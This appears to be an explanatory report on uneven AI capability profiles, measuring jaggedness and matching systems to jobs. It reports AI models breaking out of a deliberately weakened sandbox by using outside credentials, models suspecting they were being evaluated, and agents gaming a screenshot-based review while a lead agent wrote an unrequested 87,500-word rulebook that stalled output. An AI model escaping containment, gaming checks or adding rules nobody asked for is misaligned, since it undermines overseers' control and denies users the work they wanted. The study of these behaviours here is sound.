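# Evaluating deployment risk from uneven capability profiles in AI systems

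## Uneven capability and the deployment decision

Anyone who deploys an AI system has to decide how much to let it do. One system might draft contracts that a lawyer checks, while another runs for days with its own access to a company's servers. The decision is harder because current systems match or beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that look similar or easier. A system's *capability profile* is its measured level in each of several abilities or task types, without averaging them. *Jaggedness* is unevenness in that profile relative to the usual human pattern. A *peak* is an area where the system is far stronger than its general level suggests, and a *valley* is one where it is far weaker.

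The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work.

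Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had access to the model before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes how it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console with six working games from a single prompt, although he could find no public instructions for doing this. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. He also asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Cross-checks found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Its readings of the poems ignored what Auden had written about them. The model flagged none of these problems itself, but it fixed each one in minutes when Mollick asked. Mollick is not sure whether the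 model or his own instructions were to blame, and a handful of projects by one user is too little evidence to tell.

The published scores show a similar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews them and notes that Opus 5.5 keeps an edge over the newer model on a few tests where a judge rates the finished work. He still uses Opus 5.5 for editing.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged AGI"

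Researchers noticed uneven capability in machines before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, so people find them effortless and underrate how hard they are. This explanation no longer predicts well where AI will be weak. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, objects that AI has caught up with people at recognising faces and producing language, although the ancestral environment rewarded those skills too. Robotics is also improving. Mint reports a success rate of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The paradox still supports the more general point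 that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

The current vocabulary for uneven capability dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Mollick, described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with management consultants. They found that AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about as difficult. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that workers' performance rose by up to 40% on tasks inside the frontier and fell by 19 percentage points on tasks outside it. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence", a phrase that O'Toole (2026) thinks was probably inspired by the earlier one, in *Phrase*, a post to a mailing list for linguists. By April 2025 Mollick was calling the best models "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough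 areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Many of the examples that made the idea famous are now out of date. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away to get his car repaired. They told him to walk. This was a few months after AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. More recently, Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, and Mowshowitz argues that this gain alone shows the model can handle tasks that were impossible before. A single release can evidently make a list of known failures obsolete. The remaining failures are also harder to list because,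 as Mollick remarks, the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

### Why the unevenness arises

One cause of uneven capability is that some answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of problems, an automatic check marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works well for mathematics and code, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a website is joyless. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evaluation group METR, which judged the new model a substantial step above its predecessor "on verifiable tasks". That judgment fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because verifiable tasks are also the easiest for testers to score, so some of the pattern may reflect what testers could measure.

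Training data may be another cause of uneven capability. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so ordinary training data carry little trace of them and models acquire them poorly. The paper proposes training on records of the cognitive process as well as its results. If that worked, it would support the explanation, but for now the paper offers only a hypothesis and a research plan.

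Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offers a more abstract account that could cover both. Training makes many small adjustments to a model, and Shu treats their total as a budget. Shu proves that if this budget stays concentrated on a few abilities, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. The account predicts that more training on a narrow objective will not necessarily make the profile more even, and that giving a neglected ability its own objective can revive it. The theorem holds within Shu's theoretical model, but it does not establish how closely a commercial training run resembles that model.

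Direct experiments are rare, because in a large system nobody knows which intermediate steps a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented game and very small neural networks. In each round, the network sees a board with five slots, each with its own sum. To predict the next board, it needs to know only whether the first slot's sum is low, middling or high, and the position of a hidden switch set by earlier boards. Tsiokos trained networks only to make this prediction, then used a simple classifier to try to read the sums from their internal states. The classifier recovered the first slot's sum 97–98% of the time, and the sums not needed for the prediction 5–10% of the time.

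The average error was tiny, but misread boards clustered near the cutoffs between low, middling and high. On some histories that Tsiokos built specially, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences), as large an error as getting the switch the wrong way round would produce. In another experiment, Tsiokos started from a component that computed all five sums perfectly, and a single training step on the prediction task made it inexact. The networks are very small, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. Still, this second result gives some reason to suspect that an update to a deployed model can damage an ability its developer didn't mean to change.

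### What one strength says about another

Employers and licensing bodies routinely rely on the fact that human abilities go together. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does, and the examiners trust that someone who passes can also read a calendar and notice when a client has misunderstood. Karpathy, quoted in The Indian Express, contrasted AI with the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

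How well one test score predicts another ability depends on how strongly the two are correlated in the population tested. If the correlation is *r*, a linear prediction from one score accounts for *r*² of the variance in the other, which is about half at *r* = 0.7 and 4% at *r* = 0.2. A correlation measured among lawyers may not hold for a language model, which does not belong to that population. Tests for people are also designed on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. She describes a 2018 image classifier that sorted skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. It turned out to rely partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since malignant lesions were often photographed beside one. A dermatologist with the same score could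 have worked safely in a clinic without rulers, but the classifier could have been less accurate there.

AI models do have something like a general level of capability. Anthropic summarizes this level for its models in a single index, and Mowshowitz estimates that five more points on it mean roughly double the chance of success at a given task. Such an index would be useless if newer models did not tend to improve at many things together. Mitchell's claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but that "this is not the case" for AI, therefore goes too far if taken literally. Still, a buyer usually wants to know whether a particular model will manage a particular easy-looking task, and its general level is not enough to determine that.

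### Capability, reliability and propensity

*Capability* is what a system can do under the right conditions, when someone has made a real effort to elicit it. The Fermat formalisation is evidence of capability, and one success is enough to show it.

*Reliability* is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An average score is a poor measure of it. Suppose two systems each process 95% of a firm's invoices correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and all the rest right. If the firm knows this, it can send the foreign invoices to a clerk and trust the system with the others. If it doesn't, its error rate will rise when it signs a big overseas customer. In Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), errors are local and users can't easily see where they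 are, so a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively. Small changes in wording or formatting can also change a result. Mitchell's essay cites an experiment at Apple in which researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems (five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average) and several models did dramatically worse.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do, and one can rise while the other falls. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. At Mozilla, it roughly doubled the vulnerability-finding results of Mythos 5.1, an engineer there says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off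 computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Anthropic notes that the new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

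### Four options and two routes to harm

A developer or customer has roughly four options. In a *limited role*, the system works on a fixed set of tasks with restricted tools and permissions, and a person reviews the output or can undo it. As an *autonomous agent*, it plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person approving each one. Under *restricted access*, the developer withholds some abilities from most users, as Anthropic does by reserving Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has vetted. The last option is not to release the system.

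A small gap in capability can determine whether a task can be fully automated or still needs a human expert. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* describes a system for reviewing medical and scientific literature that was more accurate than human reviewers and cut twelve work-years to two days. However, it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These limitations accounted for less than 1% of the errors but still ruled out full automation, so an expert had to handle the unusual cases.

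Harm can come from either end of the profile. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources of the expert report of that name, lists malfunction and malicious use as separate sources of harm, alongside systemic risks such as those to the labour market. Valleys lead to malfunction, and an autonomous agent can malfunction without taking any step that looks like a mistake. Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct teams of agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, then told it to stop building and polish what it had. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes what happened next. The agents turned "polish" into a contest in which each new version had to beat the old one on 12 screenshots, and the teams began repairing only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote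 rules. After 12 days the rulebook, which nobody had asked for, ran to 87,500 words, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Each rule addressed a real defect, so a reviewer who saw the rules one at a time would have found little to object to.

Peaks in capability cause harm differently from weaknesses, because the system is working as intended or better. A person can use a system's ability to find software flaws in an attack. An agent with that ability can also get past a barrier that blocks its task, which is the behaviour the sandbox scenarios measure. If one ability is enough to do serious damage, good average behaviour elsewhere is little reassurance.

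Peaks and valleys also interact. Coey worries about a system that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging the intentions of the person asking, where the valley makes the peak more dangerous. A valley can also make a peak less dangerous. In a biology exercise from Anthropic's own safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, such as overrating how novel a minor variation was. For now, this poor judgement may be part of what holds back malicious users, and a developer who fixes it to help honest researchers will help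 malicious users too. Mowshowitz expects someone to find a way round these weaknesses eventually, and is not convinced that this kind of test would give advance warning.

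## Measuring how uneven a system is

Scores from different tests often can't be compared directly. A set of visual puzzles may be scored as a percentage, for example, and a mathematics contest out of 15. To say that a system is more uneven than another, or less uneven than it used to be, researchers must first put its abilities on a common scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using human performance as that scale in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They measure how far the model is from typical human performance at each task, and then how much those distances vary.

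### The jaggedness index

The procedure starts with a list of things to measure. These could be cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. The leading psychological theories have ten to twenty of them, few enough to show on one page, but it isn't clear that a model with a good memory score will do well at a job that needs memory. A list of practical skills, such as writing or coding, is more meaningful to a buyer. However, one American database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills, so any list short enough to use is somewhat arbitrary. A third option is to base the list on what people use AI for, which suits policymakers but always lags behind events.

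*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) evaluated models on ten cognitive abilities, using tests adapted from human psychology. It found that models at the time were proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored 57% overall.

The next choice is the human baseline, which can be ordinary adults or experts. Individual people are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues average over many of them. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

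*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

They then clip any result beyond a chosen limit, such as +3 or −3, so that one wildly superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. The clipped scores together are the *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is their standard deviation:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the clipped scores. A system that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below on every task, has a *J* of 0.

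Morris and colleagues work through an example using two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a contest for strong school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |

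With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two *z* scores. That gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was better on both tests and more even, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues use the two benchmarks only to illustrate the method, and two are too few to do more. The example also mixes baselines, comparing the models with people good enough to sit AIME on mathematics but with the general population on puzzles. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so if the models were compared with them, both would presumably reach the limit of +3, and *J* would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead. With the original baselines, a perfect score is worth only +2.50 on AIME and +1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would have a *J* of 0.47, however uneven it was on harder problems. As models approach perfect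 scores, *J* can therefore fall without the models becoming more even.

Better tests would fix those problems, but *J* still wouldn't show which tasks a system is good or bad at, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Suppose the first score is for writing attack code and the second is for checking drug doses. A system with scores of (+2, −1) and one with (−1, +2) both have a *J* of 1.5. The first could help a criminal and shouldn't be used in a pharmacy, while the second might be useful in a pharmacy and would be little help to a criminal. *J* can also hide a serious weakness when there are many tasks. If a system matches people on nineteen tasks and is three standard deviations below them on the twentieth, its *J* is 0.65. A system that is 0.65 standard deviations above people on half its tasks and 0.65 below on the other half has the same *J*.

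Coey argues that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as in the search for a proof, and that worst-case performance matters more when one failure could be catastrophic. *J* weights best-case and worst-case performance equally. Morris and colleagues accept that the index loses detail, and want to use it mainly to track trends, which might give early warning of safety problems. The profile is more useful than the index for decisions about a particular system.

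### Rating what each task demands

A buyer still can't tell from a jaggedness profile whether the model will cope with the next task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by rating tasks as well as models. Their system is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven rate cognitive abilities and five rate fields of knowledge. The other two rate other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks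 on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of human judges.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's logical reasoning, for instance, they plotted its success rate against the logical demand of the questions, leaving out questions that demanded more of another ability. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the ability score as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. The scores can help explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

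An ability score of 4 means that the model gets about half the level-4 questions wrong, too many for most jobs. On a logistic curve with steepness *k*, the model reaches 95% success about 2.9/*k* levels below its ability score, which is about a level and a half if *k* is 2 and almost three levels if *k* is 1. Two models with the same score can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on easy work, so a deployer should ask for the whole curve.

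To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model on the demand ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they held back whole tasks from the training data, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. In that last test, the drop was 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. A language model that they fine-tuned to make the same forecasts did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, and it took 300 hours to train,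 compared with four seconds for the classifier.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports forecast accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC for those models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which differs from the share of correct forecasts.

The fall to 0.75 should worry a buyer, because a company's own work will usually resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps in their collection. Many of the benchmarks hardly overlap in what they demand, and few of the questions are too hard for the best models. More varied questions might therefore restore some of the accuracy, but the researchers have not yet shown this. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage of hard questions must be more serious now. The scales have no upper limit, but someone still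 has to write questions for the upper levels.

The ratings also show why building a profile from benchmark names is risky. The ADeLe Team checked whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers say they do. Nine scored 0% by the team's criteria, including the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another that demands more. Some apparent valleys in a profile therefore probably just reflect harder tests. A human baseline helps because people will also find the harder test harder, but only if similar people took both tests.

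### How much one general factor explains

To a large extent, some models are better than others across the board, and the more this is true, the less their profiles matter. Researchers study this by taking many models' scores on many benchmarks and finding the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible.

The most recent evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75%, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores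 = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the first component at only about half, but Epoch AI had more gaps in its results and had to estimate the missing scores. In human intelligence testing, the figure is typically 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Sorting the benchmarks by subject makes little difference to how strongly their results correlate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This is why the group felt able to publish a single capability score for each model. The score uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale.

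Much of the general factor reflects when models were released, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any mixture of old and new models will therefore look one-dimensional. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error includes no fall. Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%.

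The variation that a general score misses is small but useful. Epoch AI found a borderline second component associated with being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw this profile immediately identified it as Claude's. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work from the other benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variance and a three-factor profile explained 81%. The plain average did better than the profile under another family of statistical methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. The typical error with the plain average was 0.47 of the standard deviation across all the models. The leading models in any one month are much closer together than the full set, so a general score could easily put two of them in the wrong order for a particular kind of work.

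Krakauer makes the more dramatic claim that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component's share peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that the leftover scores are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of around −0.25 even if the models faced no trade-offs, because when five benchmarks count about equally, the leftover scores have to sum to roughly zero.

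Studies don't agree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier studies, one of which found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with the largest explaining only a third of the shared variance. Zhu mentions another study that found eight factors. The number depends partly on the models and benchmarks, and partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

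A strong general factor doesn't prove that jaggedness is minor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. Suppose three models score +1, +2 and +3 in mathematics, relative to people, and −3, −2 and −1 at reading clocks. Each model is one step better than the last at both tasks, so a single factor explains all the differences between them, yet each has a *J* of 2. The ADeLe Team also points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all current models share, or all lack, because it doesn't vary between them. The team calls it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The clock example suggests that this is too strong, at least if "abilities" means the factors found by factor analysis.

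The reason the factor exists matters more to a deployer than its exact size. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives everything, so raising it improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If that is right, a firm with an unusual task that no developer is working on can't count on the next model to do it better, even if the general score rises.

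### Whether unevenness can be mapped at all

Morris and colleagues concede that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric" idea. A list of human abilities may omit things that models can do and people can't, and if no human can do a task at all, there is no sensible standard deviation to divide by. Clipping keeps the scores finite, but the ceiling it sets is somewhat arbitrary. Still, most deployment decisions are about work that people do now, so decision-makers need a comparison with people. The right comparison group depends on the decision. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults, which makes sense for tracking general intelligence. A hospital would want to compare the system with its own pharmacists, who can use reference books and software. The worked example from Morris and colleagues uses people without such aids.

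The choice of categories is a more serious problem for *J*. Splitting the first category of the profile (+2, −1) into three that all score +2 lowers *J* from 1.5 to 1.3, even though the system hasn't changed. Two values of *J* are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list of task categories. The ADeLe Team responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the initial choice of categories isn't very important, as long as researchers then check how well the categories predict performance. That is a reasonable defence of ADeLe, which has been through such a check, but Morris and colleagues leave the equivalent work on *J* for later.

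*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so a small gain on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a reason not to read much into the fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91. It matters less for a forecast that a system will succeed at a given task 90% of the time, because anyone can check that by counting successes.

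A profile also describes only the set-up that was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says that an evaluation should specify the system's version, settings, tools and computing budget. If a customer adds a search tool or switches to a lower effort setting, the old profile may no longer apply.

Mitchell raises a deeper doubt in The Yale Review, that models may have seen the test questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Google's protocol partly addresses this by calling for questions developers have never seen, and ADeLe's scale for how unusual a question is helps identify answers a model may have memorised. Mitchell's broader claim is that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world, and neither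 ADeLe nor the work on general factors refutes it. Zhou and colleagues predict results on one benchmark from results on others, and few of their questions involve back-and-forth or adapting to events. Zhu likewise leaves open whether the leaderboard scores predict performance in professional work.

Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the measured profile with the one users experience. If the two differ, either the users don't know how to get the best out of the system or the benchmarks don't resemble their work. This comparison would catch some of the problems that worry Mitchell, but she also points out that a job is more than a set of separate tasks, because the person doing it has to understand how they fit together. A profile that scores each ability separately would miss a weakness in that understanding, and an employer would probably find it only by trying the system on the job.

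## Matching a capability profile to a role

No employer can try every system on every job, so some of the matching has to be done by calculation. The simplest method is to weight a system's error rate on each type of task by the firm's *task mix*, the share of each type in the work the system will do. This takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, and the result can be very different from the headline score.

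### The average over someone else's work

Suppose a system gets 1% of routine letters wrong, 5% of contract summaries and 30% of foreign tax forms. The benchmark consists mostly of letters, but half the work at an import firm is tax forms.

| | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Summaries | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Tax forms | 30% | 10% | 50% |
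| **Average error rate** | | **5.1%** | **16.7%** |

The system is the same in both cases, but the firm sees more than three times as many errors as the benchmark suggests.

A short derivation shows when this happens. Let *ℓ* be the expected loss on a task type, *b* its share of the benchmark and *u* its share of the firm's work. The difference between the loss in use and the loss on the benchmark is

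Σ*uℓ* − Σ*bℓ* = Σ*b*(*u*/*b* − 1)*ℓ*

The ratio *r* = *u*/*b* measures how much more common a task type is at the firm than on the benchmark. Its average, weighted by the benchmark's shares, is always 1, because the firm's shares add up to 1. The right-hand side is therefore a covariance:

loss in use − loss on benchmark = Cov(*r*, *ℓ*)

In the example, *r* is 1/3 for letters, 1 for summaries and 5 for tax forms. Letters contribute 0.6 × (−2/3) × 1 = −0.4 percentage points, summaries contribute nothing, and tax forms contribute 0.1 × 4 × 30 = 12. The total is 11.6 points, the difference between 16.7% and 5.1%.

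Gans (2026) states in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that an organisation loses more in use than the benchmark suggests if, and only if, its most common tasks are the system's weakest. Under the formula, how common a task is must be measured relative to its share of the benchmark. Summaries make up 30% of both the firm's work and the benchmark, so they add nothing to the difference. The covariance can also be negative. A firm whose work was 80% letters, 15% summaries and 5% tax forms would have an error rate of about 3%, lower than the advertised rate.

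Reweighting can also change which system is best. Suppose a rival gets 4% of letters, 6% of summaries and 12% of tax forms wrong. Its error rate is 5.4% on the benchmark, slightly worse than the first system's, but 8.6% at the import firm, about half the first system's. If some errors cost more than others, the firm should multiply the error rate for each type of task by the cost of an error on it before averaging. If a wrong tax form costs £500 and any other mistake costs £10, the first system's expected loss per task is about £15 on the benchmark's mix and £75 on the firm's.

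A firm can't reweight benchmark results to match its own work if the developer publishes only one overall score, which is why Gans wants providers to report performance by task category. Even then, reweighting can't show how the system performs on tasks that the benchmark leaves out. Category averages can also hide a mismatch, since the firm's tax forms may be harder than the ones in the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* reports that people working in product and policy often judged benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, because the targets were poorly defined or didn't reflect real use. Some of those benchmarks were built in-house for a specific task, so a firm's own test may not be relevant either.

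A firm that doesn't know its task mix can still check how much a model's error rate varies between task categories. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests reporting this variation, or the score in the worst tenth of categories, alongside the average. If every category has an error rate near 5%, the mix hardly matters. The paper also points out that Chatbot Arena, where people compare models on prompts they write themselves, is closer to real use than a fixed set of questions. But those prompts may be nothing like an import firm's.

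### Why users may meet the weak spots more often

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a reason to expect users' experience to be worse than the benchmark average. Its mathematical model places possible tasks along a line. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its error is largest in the middle of a long gap.

The paper compares this to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, and the longer ones sag more. An inspector who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they should refuse to cross, even though the inspector's average is within that limit.

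Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The experienced gap is the average gap multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the multiplier is 1.36. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced gap to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Similarly, a bigger model can make fewer errors everywhere and remain just as uneven.

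The bridge also shows how a manager and the staff can disagree about a system even when both are right about what they have seen. A manager who relies on the benchmark and can accept 6 metres will approve the bridge, but the staff, who have to walk across it, will find it unacceptable.

The argument depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line, but real demand is uneven. Developers concentrate on what many customers want, so the most common tasks overall may be among the ones systems handle best. The covariance would then be negative for a typical customer. A firm with unusual work has more reason to expect disappointing performance. The model is also purely theoretical, so it gives no estimate of the difference for any actual product.

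### Gaining from a system that fails overall

A firm can also change the task mix, which is a major reason to limit a system's role, since the role determines which tasks the system gets.

Suppose that each correct task gains the import firm 1 and each error loses it 8. If the firm uses the system for everything, it gets 0.833 × 1 − 0.167 × 8, or about −0.50 per task, and should reject the system. If it knows that most of the errors are on tax forms and gives all of those to an accountant, the system's letters and summaries yield 0.483 − 0.136, or about 0.35 per task in the original workload, before counting the accountant's work. With these values, the system is worth using on any task type where its error rate is below one in nine.

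*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* proves a general version of this result. A user who could see the likely error on each task before deciding whether to delegate it would always gain something, however poor the system's average, because some tasks lie close to a point covered by the system's knowledge. At the level of quality where delegating without this information only just breaks even, the user would gain about a third of what a flawless system would provide, according to the paper's formula. Knowing where the system fails is also most valuable at that level, because an informed user would delegate few tasks to a much worse system and nearly all tasks to a much better one.

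Nobody has such complete knowledge in practice. Staff learn where a system fails by using it and checking the results. In the model, they learn faster when the work is narrow and follows stable templates than when it is varied, which is another reason to limit roles. But staff who avoid a task stop getting evidence about it. A firm that sends all its tax forms to the accountant won't find out if a new version can handle them, so it should retest the excluded tasks after each upgrade. It should also retest the permitted tasks, because an upgrade could make performance worse. The model assumes this never happens, but Tsiokos's small networks lost accuracy in an ability after a single training step.

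The paper also explains why two sensible buyers might choose different systems. One system has a lower average error but makes large errors in a few areas, while the other is more even. If large errors do disproportionate damage, the more even system is the better choice above a certain level of stakes. A hospital could therefore be right to choose the more even system, and a marketing agency with the same task mix could be right to choose the other.

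### Scoring a system against a job

These calculations need error rates for a firm's own types of task, which a firm considering a new use rarely has. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to do without these rates by describing both the system and the work in terms of the same underlying abilities.

The researchers started with 18 abilities from psychology and, following the ADeLe method, wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability a question demands. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated questions from 22 benchmarks. Their ratings didn't agree on attention or on remembering to carry out a plan, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions because some demands nearly always occur together. The process left 19,535 usable questions.

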